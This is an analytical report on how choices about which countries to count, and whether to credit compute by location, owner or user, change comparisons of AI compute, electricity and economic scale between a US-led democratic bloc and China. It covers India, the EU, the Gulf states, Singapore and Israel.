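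### How a dataset can drop Taiwan without anyone deciding it

Some authors leave Taiwan out by accident. BACI, a widely used database of world trade, has no row for Taiwan and puts its exports under "Other Asia, nes" ("not elsewhere specified"). Someone who looks up Rhodium's 37 states by country code will find only 36, but the total will look complete because the spreadsheet counts Taiwan as zero.

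For chips this is a very large zero. World Trade Atlas gives "Other Asia, nes" 23.9 percent of the world's exports of integrated circuits in 2024, the largest share of any entry, ahead of China with 17.6 and South Korea with 17.2. South Korea alone trails China. South Korea plus the oddly named aggregate has 41.1 percent, more than twice China's share. (These are all kinds of chips, with no separate code for the ones AI uses.)

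A search for "Taiwan" finds it in some statistical tables and not in others. The World Bank's development indicators have no entry for it, the International Monetary Fund lists "Taiwan Province of China", and the OECD uses "Chinese Taipei". Company accounts can also lead an author to count Taiwan with China. Apple's "Greater China" sales include Taiwan, so an author who enters them under China adds Taiwan's sales to China's total.

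Hong Kong raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Stanford AI Index charts in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) count Hong Kong as part of China, whereas BACI lists the two separately. But the choice makes a large difference in the trade data, because chips pass through Hong Kong on their way elsewhere. Hong Kong imported $219.3 billion of chips in 2024, more than mainland China did. Including it nearly doubles China's purchases from "Other Asia", from $48 billion to $94 billion.

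Leaving Hong Kong out of China's total misses chips that go on to the mainland, but including it counts some chips twice, since $73 billion of its imports came from mainland China. Including it also counts chips that were only passing through to third countries. A comparison has to treat Hong Kong the same way in every dataset it uses, or what counts as China will differ from one measure to the next.

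## How much do India and the European Union add?

China generated about 10,580 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and the United States 4,520. Most US partners generate far too little to close that gap. The exceptions are the EU, whose 27 members generated about 2,800 TWh, and India, with 2,080. But China still generates more than the United States, the EU and India combined, as Evans and Nam (2026) note in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. Which side leads in electricity therefore depends on whether an author counts India and the EU, and on which smaller allies the author adds.

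### The electricity count, list by list

Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that adding the major allies changes the comparison substantially, and that with India the coalition "pulls well ahead" of China. They used 2024 data, and the table repeats the sum with the 2025 data that the energy think tank Ember released alongside Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues' *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). Figures are rounded to the nearest 10 TWh, and bold marks where the bloc leads.

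| Bloc | Electricity in 2025, TWh | Margin over China | Margin over China plus Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 4,520 | −6,060 | −7,250 |
| US, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea | 7,410 | −3,170 | −4,370 |
| The same six and India | 9,490 | −1,090 | −2,290 |
| The same six and the EU | 10,200 | −380 | −1,570 |
| The same six, the EU and India | 12,280 | **+1,700** | **+510** |
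| US and all its treaty allies | 10,950 | **+370** | −820 |
| Rhodium's G7+ | 11,090 | **+510** | −680 |
| Doshi's list | 12,970 | **+2,390** | **+1,200** |
| Doshi's list without India | 10,890 | **+310** | −880 |

Carnegie's finding on India holds up with the newer data. With the allies that Phillips-Robins and colleagues name, including the EU, the bloc is 380 TWh behind China, and adding India puts it 1,700 TWh ahead. Without the EU, the bloc trails China even with India.

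Without India, the deficit is narrow enough for the smaller allies to reverse it. Turkey generates about 350 TWh, Thailand 190, Norway 160 and the Philippines 120, which puts the full set of treaty allies 370 TWh ahead of China. Excluding Turkey would cut that lead to 20 TWh, and China would then be ahead if its total included Hong Kong's 37 TWh, which Ember lists separately. Carnegie's chart probably uses the fuller set, since it covers all US allies among the world's 50 largest generators.

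Russia generated 1,190 TWh of electricity. Five of the blocs generated more than China alone, but the three without India fall behind when Russia's output is added to China's. On these lists, a democratic lead over China and Russia combined therefore depends on including India.

These margins would not last long at recent growth rates. According to Fulghum and colleagues, electricity demand grew in 2025 by 503 TWh in China and 49 TWh in India, and their figures imply growth of about 130 TWh in the United States. Without India, the bloc was roughly level with China in 2024 and, if demand in the other allied countries did not grow, fell behind within a year. With India, at the same rates, the bloc's 1,700 TWh lead over China would last a little over five years, and its 510 TWh lead over China and Russia combined would last less than two. But mild weather held down India's growth in 2025. It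 had exceeded 100 TWh in each of the previous four years, and a return to that pace would extend the 1,700 TWh lead by about a year.

### Why total generation is a weak guide to power for AI

Rhodium's 37 states generate more electricity than China, yet Rhodium scores China ahead in energy. The score appears to be based on how much power each side could spare for data centres in 2030, not on total generation. Nearly all the electricity in the table is already in use. Data centres of all kinds used 788 TWh worldwide in 2025, about 2 percent of demand, according to Energy Institute figures that Evans and Nam report.

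India shows the problem most clearly. It uses 1.4 megawatt-hours of electricity a year per person, about a third of the world average and a tenth of the American figure. Its 2,080 TWh already supply the homes and factories of the world's most populous country, and nobody expects India to divert that electricity to AI. A bloc therefore gains from India only the new supply that can be built there and connected to data centres.

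Connecting to the grid is often the slow part of powering a data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collect reported waits for a connection of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and in Northern Virginia, and one to three in the United States as a whole. In India, a typical power line between states takes 30 to 36 months to build, and land disputes routinely add years. Their financial model compares how much money the same 100-megawatt data centre would make in ten countries. India comes fifth and Germany last, mostly because of delays. If India could build a year faster, it would rise to second. Annual generation figures, such as Germany's 500 TWh, don't reflect these delays.

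The totals also don't show how much electricity costs. Wholesale electricity prices in the EU and Japan rose by more than 30 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, after the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz pushed up gas prices. The United States was much less affected, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*.

China's lead over the United States in electricity also matters less for AI because China runs short of chips before it runs short of power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that it has more than enough electricity and land for every chip it can plausibly produce. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centres worldwide will draw more than 100 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. Drawing 100 GW continuously would use 876 TWh a year, or 8 percent of what China generates now. Russia's electricity would mostly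 add to a surplus, so counting it changes which side leads in the table but gives China no more chips.

### India's data centres and its researchers

India had 1.57 GW of data centre capacity in August 2026, up from about 0.375 GW in 2020, according to an official factsheet reported in IANS's *India’s data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026). This covers all data centres, so the part used for AI is smaller. India supplies 17 percent of the electricity in the bloc that includes it and the EU. But it supplies only about 2.5 percent of the combined data centre capacity of India, the United States and the EU, based on BCG's figures for the other two.

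India's plans are much bigger than its present capacity. The Adani Group has announced a 5 GW AI platform by 2035, and Google has committed $15 billion to the region around Visakhapatnam, according to IANS's *India among frontrunners in global race for AI data centres* (2026). But the property consultancy Knight Frank counts only 0.32 GW under construction, with 2.92 GW committed and 5.41 GW at an early stage, according to IANS's *India's data centre pipeline reaches 8.33 GW driven by AI adoption* (2026), so less than 4 percent of the total is being built.

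Another consultancy, JLL, expects India to reach 6 GW by 2029, according to IANS's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026). Developers delivered 0.085 GW in the first half of 2026, and they would have to build about seven times as fast as that to go from 1.6 GW to 6 GW by the end of 2029. That is possible because large sites open in big steps, but most of the announced Indian capacity that a comparison might credit to the bloc is still only planned.

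A good part of what does get built will serve American companies. Tech Times reports in *Meta Lands First India AI Data Center* (2026) that Meta is leasing a 168-megawatt data centre in Jamnagar that the Indian conglomerate Reliance builds and operates. That one site equals more than a tenth of India's present capacity, and it counts as Indian by location but American by use. JLL expects the largest cloud companies to build nearly 30 percent of new Indian capacity for themselves. Where those companies are American and own the chips, a count by owner includes that compute in the bloc's total whether or not India is a member. India's membership therefore affects the bloc's compute mainly when an author counts by location.

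The same goes for people. BCG assigns leading AI researchers to the country of the institution they work for, so someone who studied in Chennai and works in California is already in the American total. Suppose that 100 leading researchers come from India and 80 of them have moved to the United States. Leaving India out then lowers the bloc's total by 20 if the author counts by workplace and by 100 if the author counts by nationality, even though 80 of those researchers still work in the United States. An author who cites the number of Indians in AI as a reason to include India should check how many of them the American figure already includes.

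### Allied scale without India

Doshi's claim that the coalition has more than twice China's GDP still holds without India, but barely. The ratios below use rounded International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025, published in October 2025.

| Doshi's coalition as a multiple of China's GDP | With India | Without India |
|---|---|---|
| At purchasing power parity | about 2.5 | about 2.1 |
| At market exchange rates | about 3.8 | about 3.6 |

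India's economy is about 43 percent the size of China's at purchasing power parity and about 21 percent at market rates. Prices are lower in India than in China, so adjusting for local prices enlarges India's economy more than China's. Adding India to the democratic bloc therefore increases the bloc's economy, relative to China's, about twice as much at purchasing power parity as at market rates.

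Without India, the purchasing-power ratio is just above two, and dropping Mexico as well would bring it just below. At market rates, neither country makes much difference. Doshi reportedly gave a threefold lead in a speech, which is lower than both market-rate figures in the table, so Doshi was either being cautious or using a shorter list.

### Should India be counted?

The case for counting India has grown stronger in 2026. India has signed both Pax Silica's founding declaration and the San Francisco Declaration, which support American plans for the AI supply chain. Its AI data centres run largely on American chips, and American companies are among the biggest investors in new ones. If India moved closer to China, Washington could restrict those chips, and India has no other comparable supplier.

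However, India has stayed out of military alliances since independence. Russia has long been a major supplier of its weapons and, since 2022, of its oil. India also belongs to BRICS alongside Russia and China. Its relations with Washington have been strained too. Doshi, who includes India in the coalition, acknowledges that President Trump raised tariffs on India above those on China. India's reliance on American chips does not show that it would side with the United States, since China's own AI companies have also relied on them for years.

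Rhodium leaves India out of the bloc and treats it as a market both sides compete for. That seems the better choice when comparing what the bloc could rely on in a crisis. Including India is easier to defend when comparing where American companies can build data centres over the next few years, because that requires only that India keep welcoming them.

An author who can't decide whether to count India could count part of its output and see how large that part must be for the bloc to lead. In the electricity table, the bloc with the EU but without India trails China by 380 TWh, which is 18 percent of India's output, so adding a fifth of that output would put the bloc ahead. To lead China and Russia combined, the bloc would need at least three-quarters of it. Counting a fifth is easy to accept but counting three-quarters is not, so the case for a democratic lead in electricity is much weaker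 when Russia is counted with China.

### The EU as one member, as seven or not at all

The EU has signed Pax Silica as a body, but only seven of its members have signed separately. An author who defines the bloc as the signatories can therefore count all 27 members, only those seven, or none. Each choice gives a different result for electricity.

| Pax Silica signatories, with | Electricity in 2025, TWh | Margin over China | Margin over China plus Russia |
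|---|---|---|---|
| No EU members | 9,940 | −640 | −1,830 |
| The seven that signed themselves | 11,200 | **+620** | −570 |
| All 27, through the EU's signature | 12,730 | **+2,160** | **+960** |

The seven EU members that have signed separately are Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden. They generate less than half of the EU's electricity, mainly because France, its largest producer, is not among them. By contrast, a treaty rule removes only the four EU members outside NATO, which together generate 110 TWh a year, about as much as Sweden and Finland do in five months.

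Counting the EU as one member instead of 27 can change which country ranks first in research, but it doesn't change the democratic bloc's total share of papers.

EU members have very unequal amounts of AI compute. Italy has no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that France will have 37 percent of Europe's AI compute by 2031 and Germany 9 percent, counting Norway and Britain as part of Europe. Counting only the seven signatories would therefore leave out France, the EU's largest producer of electricity and largest planned host of AI compute, but keep the country that matters most for chips.

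### A small share of compute, and the machines behind all of it

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the EU holds less than 5 percent of the world's AI compute. Google alone holds about a quarter. All the major AI data centres that companies have publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than the single site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

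Europe 2031 estimates that Europe's share has fallen from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025 to roughly 5 percent, and projects that it will rise to 8 percent in 2028 before slipping back to just above 5 percent in 2031. Europe's AI data centre capacity would grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031, but its share would end up almost unchanged because everyone else is building too. The forecast may be too high, since it assumes that most announced projects go ahead.

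Leaving out the EU therefore does little to reduce the amount of compute located in the bloc. On Epoch AI's customs count, subtracting the EU's 5 percentage points from the 90 percent held outside China still leaves the bloc with more than eight times as much compute as China.

The loss is much larger in chipmaking tools. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Europe 2031 assumes around 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. If they made only AI chips, they could in theory supply 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards, a little over 1 GW per machine. Two machines would then supply as much compute over those years as all of Europe's AI data centres will have at the end of 2026. If only half of the machines' output went to AI, at most four would be needed.

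Europe 2031 forecasts that worldwide compute growth will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, chiefly because of bottlenecks around EUV machines. If that is right, the whole bloc's compute growth will depend partly on deliveries from one town in the Netherlands. Goujon and colleagues make the general point that American dominance in AI chips depends on single suppliers of equipment and materials in Asia and Europe.

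The Netherlands could not provide these machines alone, because their mirrors come from Zeiss and their lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. A list with the Netherlands but without Germany would therefore lack essential parts. Both countries are among the seven EU members that signed Pax Silica individually, so for lithography, at least, counting those seven is nearly as good as counting all 27.

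An author could therefore use accurate figures to describe the EU as either a minor member of the bloc or an indispensable one. The EU's share of compute is the better guide to how much AI it can run today, but is nearly useless for predicting how many chips the bloc can make in five years.

### Does European independence reduce what the EU adds?

European governments have reasons to want to depend less on the United States. BCG recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to a newly released model, Fable 5, and the company had to withdraw it from all customers. Goujon and colleagues describe a backlash from industry and middle powers, who saw that someone else could cut off their access. Doshi lists reasons beyond AI why partners want to reduce their exposure to America, including tariffs on allies and a threat to seize territory from a NATO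 member.

Europe has built little in response. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest for its "AI Gigafactories", large sites meant to give Europe its own computing capacity. In June 2026, more than a year after the announcement, Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported that construction had not begun. France has turned to the United Arab Emirates for a joint data centre venture worth more than $30 billion, which reduces its reliance on American money but hardly makes it self-sufficient.

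Europe 2031 also describes an ambitious version of its scenario, in which Europe triples its share of AI compute to 15 percent by 2031. About nine points of the gain come from the United States' share and one and a half from China's. The combined share of the United States and Europe stays at around 75 percent, but the American share alone falls from just under 70 percent to about 60. The decision to include Europe in the bloc therefore matters more if Europe becomes more independent.

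This kind of independence would still depend on American technology. In the ambitious version, Europe uses its place in the supply chain to obtain more US-made chips for its own data centres. American chip designers also depend on Europe, because they need ASML's machines. But ASML makes the light sources for those machines in San Diego, which gives Washington a say in where the machines go. Doshi expects some ties to strengthen, because Europe may sell more to America as its exports to China fall, and allies may come to rely more on American AI models.

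These shared supply chains are a good reason not to leave the EU out of the bloc. They are weaker evidence that the EU would follow American policy, because mutual dependence gives each side the means to refuse the other. If the EU left the bloc without joining China, the bloc's margin would shrink by half as much as if the EU switched to China's side.

The United States, its five named allies, the EU and India together generate 1,700 TWh more electricity than China. They would still lead if an author left out 60 percent of the EU's output. With Russia counted on China's side, an author could leave out only 18 percent of the EU's output before they lost the lead.

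A percentage discount makes less sense for lithography, because the EU either lets ASML deliver its machines and send engineers to maintain them or it doesn't. So far it has allowed both, and Dutch export rules have kept EUV machines out of China.

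## How much do the Gulf states, Singapore and Israel add?

Few of the world's AI chips are in the Gulf states, Singapore or Israel, so these states add little to the bloc's installed compute by location. They look much bigger by other measures. The UAE has announced one of the largest data centre projects outside the United States, Nvidia invoiced almost a fifth of its sales through Singapore in one recent year, and engineers in Israel design chips and networks for American companies. How much each state adds depends at least as much on which of these an author credits to it as on whether the author includes it in the bloc.

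### What runs in the Gulf and what is only planned

The biggest Gulf project is a 5-gigawatt (GW) AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls, leads the work. The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI.

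Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the first two buildings will open around 1 December 2026, with 200 megawatts (MW) for computing equipment and 253,000 H100-equivalents. The full gigawatt, with about 2.02 million H100-equivalents, would follow in January 2028. The latest satellite image behind these dates, from November 2025, shows both buildings partly finished and no clear sign of others. The page still lists current compute as zero. An analyst using it could therefore count zero, 253,000 or 2.02 million H100-equivalents, depending on the date chosen.

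Microsoft said in November 2025 that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips running in the UAE and licences for 60,400 more. Together, these come to about 26,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of Stargate UAE's first phase.

Public figures for Saudi Arabia and Qatar are mostly targets. Humain, a company set up by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, aims for 1.9 GW by 2030, according to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports that Nvidia was to supply Humain with up to 600,000 chips, and puts the combined announced projects of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE at 8 to 10 GW.

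| State | Running in late 2026 | Planned | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Microsoft's chips; Stargate UAE's first 200 MW due in December | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE by early 2028 | G42 (probably), Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft's customers |
| Saudi Arabia | No reliable public total | 1.9 GW by 2030 for Humain alone | Humain, Amazon | Humain's and Amazon's customers, including xAI |
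| Qatar | No reliable public total | A $20 billion venture, announced in December 2025 | Qai, a state-backed company, and the Canadian investor Brookfield | Not yet clear |

Converting planned gigawatts into compute also requires guessing which chips the sites will use. Epoch AI projects about 1,270 H100-equivalents per megawatt in Stargate UAE's first phase and 2,210 in the rest, presumably because later chips do more with the same power. At the site's overall average, 8 to 10 GW would support 16 to 20 million H100-equivalents. That is about as much compute as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025, but the total is meaningful only when compared with a projection of what everyone else will have when the Gulf sites open.

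### How a ranking put the UAE in second place

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by a company that sells data centre services, gives the United States 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the UAE 23.1 million, Saudi Arabia 7.2 million and China 0.4 million. Its top ten countries add up to 79 million, but most of that compute did not exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at around 20 million in May 2026. The stock had tripled during 2025, so the world started that year with about 7 million.

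TRG took 746 clusters from Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset, which lists planned systems as well as working ones. Its figures make sense only if it added the two together:

- **Power.** The ranking gives the UAE and Saudi Arabia 8.8 GW between them, which fits the 8 to 10 GW of projects that the Gulf states have announced, not what they had built.
- **Chips.** It gives the UAE 188,000 chips, so each would have to do the work of 123 H100s. Nvidia's GB300, a recent model, does the work of about two and a half. The dataset probably had performance estimates for planned sites but no chip counts.
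- **South Korea.** It comes fourth with 5.1 million H100-equivalents. Yet in June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major concentration of AI chips operating there.

The Federal Reserve used the same dataset more carefully, charting planned clusters separately and leaving China out of that chart because information on Chinese plans is limited. TRG in effect compared planned Gulf clusters with an incomplete list of China's existing ones. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, five times TRG's figure.

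People have repeated the ranking as if the chips were already installed. A chart on Voronoi places the UAE second, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents, and describes the Gulf states as turning oil income into digital strength. Adding TRG's figures for the UAE and Saudi Arabia to the American total would raise it by 76 percent, while adding only the first phase of Stargate UAE would raise it by less than 1 percent.

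### One campus credited three ways

Stargate UAE is in the UAE, G42 probably owns its chips, and OpenAI is to use them. The table shows how counting the site by location, owner or user changes a bloc's total, with and without the UAE as a member. For simplicity, the United States is the only other member. The world's stock of compute is assumed to start at 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and grow 2.5-fold a year, with the American share staying at 72 percent. The totals differ only in how they count this site.

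| Stargate UAE credited by | Country credited | End of 2026, UAE left out | End of 2026, UAE counted | Start of 2028, UAE left out | Start of 2028, UAE counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | UAE | 36.00 million | 36.25 million | 90 million | 92 million |
| Owner (probably G42) | UAE | 36.00 million | 36.25 million | 90 million | 92 million |
| User (OpenAI) | US | 36.25 million | 36.25 million | 92 million | 92 million |

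The UAE's membership makes no difference in the user row. The owner row is the least certain. Epoch AI notes that reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If Oracle owned the chips at Stargate UAE, the owner row would match the user row.

Even who counts as the user is debatable. Larry Ellison of Oracle says the finished cluster could connect every government agency and business in the UAE to the most advanced models. OpenAI would run those models, but Emiratis would use them, so an author who credits compute to the final customer might still credit much of it to the UAE.

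Even when finished, Stargate UAE would add only about 2 percent to the American total, so it would not change the American lead much. It could make a bigger difference to China. If China had 10 percent of the world's compute at the start of 2028, it would have 12.5 million H100-equivalents, and renting all of Stargate UAE would increase the compute available to Chinese companies by 16 percent. The balance therefore depends more on who may use Gulf chips than on whether the UAE is counted in the democratic bloc.

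Gulf money creates the same problem in reverse. MGX, an Emirati investment company, is a founding partner of the Stargate project in the United States. A comparison that leaves out the UAE and sorts data centres by location would still count the ones MGX helps to pay for as American, although they are partly Emirati-owned.

### Who may buy the chips?

In May 2025 the UAE and the United States reached a preliminary deal on hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites in return for access to American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. That November, the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain.

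The UAE has since gained much better terms than its neighbours. On 10 July 2026, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that face tighter controls and into Country Group A:5, which contains NATO members and other close partners. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only country in the group that belongs to none of the international export-control agreements.

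Even after the upgrade, advanced chips for the UAE fall under a separate system in which the US approves particular organisations, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, corrects press reports that the rule simply removed licensing requirements. The UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI can now receive chips without individual licences. MGX still has to apply for licences, though the department promises to review its applications favourably.

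G42's earlier licences were contentious in Washington, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system leaves no room for that debate within the administration. So who uses the chips, the part of the deal that matters most to the balance with China, now depends more on G42 keeping its commitments.

The terms of the Gulf licences may change again. Combs (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, reported another Commerce rule in mid-November. Anyone citing the licences should give their dates, as with the chips.

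### Should the bloc rely on the Gulf?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend working with the Gulf states but not depending on them. The attraction is that data centres can open sooner there. They estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, whereas a developer in the United States may have to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners. In their financial model, the same 100 MW data centre is worth 3.5 percent more over its life in the UAE than in the United States.

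That lead leaves out the war with Iran. The researchers therefore tested two scenarios:

| Scenario | Delay | Increase in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | Annual war insurance, share of investment | UAE's value compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

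The insurance figures may be too low. The paper also cites an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf had risen nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. An owner who insured a whole site at that rate would pay 5 percent of its value, five times what the worse scenario assumes. Owners may insure only part of a site, and prices may have fallen since, but the model's insurance assumption still favors the UAE.

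Phillips-Robins and colleagues object on political grounds too, describing the Gulf governments as uncomfortably close to China and eager to use AI for surveillance and social control. They also doubt that the Gulf could serve everyone, because it is far from users in Asia and Oceania and many countries require some data to stay within their borders.

The main argument on the other side is that China would step in if the United States stayed away. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) argues that clear security standards encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese. But China could hardly supply these projects now. At Huawei's late-2025 rate of 132,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, filling Stargate UAE's first phase would take about half a year of its entire output, and filling the whole gigawatt would take almost four years. Epoch AI expects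 Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. For the next few years, the more realistic danger is that Chinese companies use American chips in the Gulf.

Electricity is the one measure on which the Gulf could change who leads. The six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council generated just over 800 TWh in 2023. The United States, its five named allies and the EU together trail China by 380 TWh, so adding all six Gulf states would put them ahead even without India. The UAE and Qatar, the two that signed Pax Silica, generate only about 220 TWh between them, too little to close the gap. Saudi Arabia generates a little over 400 TWh and could close it alone, but it fails every membership rule.

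Little of this electricity is available for AI, though. The finished 5 GW campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). AI data centres worldwide may draw more than 100 GW by 2030, which would require more electricity than the entire Gulf generates.

The Gulf's planned 8 to 10 GW would be at most a tenth of that demand. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could give its hosts leverage if they could credibly threaten to switch it off. A Gulf government could therefore withhold compute that a bloc counts as its own.

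### What has happened since the strikes

In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. The World Economic Forum (2026) calls this the first time anyone targeted data centres in a war. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also come under attack.

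Sources told Reuters in September that the UAE's 5 GW campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, halls inside mountains. The first phase was to go ahead with some added protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect costs or dates. Epoch AI's January 2028 date for the full gigawatt assumes many buildings going up on one site, so it could slip.

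Opinions differ on how much investment the Gulf will lose. The Middle East Institute argues that the attacks did not drive investors away. The World Economic Forum expects the Gulf's ambitions to survive, but with a lasting slowdown as money moves to safer places. The Next Web reports that when CNBC asked American companies about their plans, Amazon cited its chief executive's excitement about investing in the region for the long term, while Google and Microsoft declined to comment. Continued work on Stargate UAE is weak evidence for either view because its builders had started before the war. Companies' decisions about whether to commit to the later phases will be stronger evidence.

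Epoch AI does not expect even a prolonged conflict to affect the global compute buildout much unless it escalates dramatically.

The war has also pulled the UAE closer to Washington. In its July rule, the Commerce Department cited the UAE's "key role" in advancing American interests during the campaign against Iran. But CSIS finds that Gulf governments are asking whether their alignment with the United States made them targets. Counting the UAE as part of the bloc is now easier to justify than it was in 2025, but its data centres are less dependable.

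### Singapore's invoices

Singapore is a much smaller destination for AI chips than Nvidia's billing figures suggest. In the year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18 percent, of Nvidia's revenue, more than customers billed in China or Taiwan. But shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of revenue, according to the company's annual report, because many customers handle their invoices there and have the products sent elsewhere. Two percent of Nvidia's $130.5 billion revenue is $2.6 billion, so the billing figure is at least nine times the value of the goods shipped to Singapore. The value of what stayed there may be lower still, since buyers can send chips on to other countries.

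Nvidia told investors in 2025 that customers based in the United States accounted for over 99 percent of its data centre computing sales billed in Singapore. If an author counts chips billed in Singapore as Singapore's and leaves Singapore out of the bloc, the bloc's total omits chips that American companies bought. If the author includes Singapore and also counts the purchases that American cloud companies report, those chips are counted twice.

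Trade statistics can exaggerate Singapore's role too. It has 7 percent of world trade in AI-related goods, according to Allianz Trade figures in The Asset. South Korea has 6 percent, despite its large memory-chip industry, and Japan has 3 percent. Singapore's larger share is probably due in large part to goods that pass through its port.

Singapore has substantial assets. In 2024 its government counted more than 1.4 GW of data centres of all kinds, almost as much as India had two years later. It also hosts about a tenth of the world's chip production, mostly older types, but foreign companies such as Micron and GlobalFoundries own much of it. Micron is building a plant there to package the stacked memory that AI chips need, and whether that plant counts as Singaporean or American depends on whether assets are assigned by location or by owner.

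### Companies that change country

Some companies in Singapore began in China. DayOne, which has its headquarters in Singapore, was the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data centre operator that kept a minority stake when the two separated. Epoch AI tracks two of DayOne's large AI sites, both across the border in Johor, Malaysia. These sites count as Malaysian by location and Singaporean by the operator's headquarters, and an author who looks at the company's origins might put them on China's side. The chips inside may belong to a different company.

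Such ties worried some American analysts well before 2026. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the January 2025 export rule, Jimmy Goodrich described a development near Singapore by the Malaysian company YTL Power, which had announced deals with both Nvidia and the Chinese data-centre operator GDS. GDS's data centre was across the street from a large Nvidia cluster. GDS did not necessarily use the Nvidia chips, but the example shows that a cluster's location reveals little about who has interests around it.

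AI developers can move even more easily than data centres. The company behind Manus, an AI agent, started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it was buying the company, and Chinese authorities then reviewed the deal. Within one year, an author could have listed Manus under China, Singapore or the United States.

US guidance from May 2026 confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the buyer is in Singapore, Malaysia or the UAE, Mondaq reports. This covers a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, but a company that moves its headquarters to Singapore and has no Chinese parent would fall outside this test, even if its founders and engineers stay the same. In a bloc comparison, listing such companies separately and showing the total with and without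 them is safer than assigning them by registered address.

### Israel's engineers and their American owners

Much of Israel's contribution to AI is engineering inside American companies. In 2020 Nvidia paid about $7 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli company that made the equipment that links chips so that thousands can work on one model. Nvidia still develops much of its networking in Israel, where it employs about 5,000 people. Networking brought Nvidia $13 billion in the year to January 2025, a tenth of its revenue.

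Amazon bought another Israeli chip company, Annapurna Labs, in 2015. Annapurna's engineers, some in Israel and some in the United States, design the Trainium chips that account for much of Amazon's AI compute. In late 2025 Amazon was shipping more AI compute than Huawei. Intel runs a chip plant in Kiryat Gat and owns Habana Labs, which designed Intel's Gaudi AI chips in Israel. Google and Apple also have chip design teams in the country.

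Israel also has AI companies of its own. AI21 Labs trains language models, and Hailo designs chips that run AI in cameras and cars. But successful start-ups often come under American ownership. In December 2024, Nvidia completed its purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides chips among many tasks. A count by owner would list Run:ai as American from then on, even though its engineers did not relocate.

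Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that about 2 percent of LinkedIn members in Israel had AI skills or jobs, the highest share among the countries it compared. But Israel has only about ten million people, and it produces less than 0.5 percent of machine-learning papers by ASPI's count.

Israel's installed compute appears to be small. Two well-known systems are Nvidia's Israel-1, with 2,048 H100 chips, and a data centre run by the Dutch company Nebius, with about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Together they have around 11,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.1 percent of the world total at the end of 2025.

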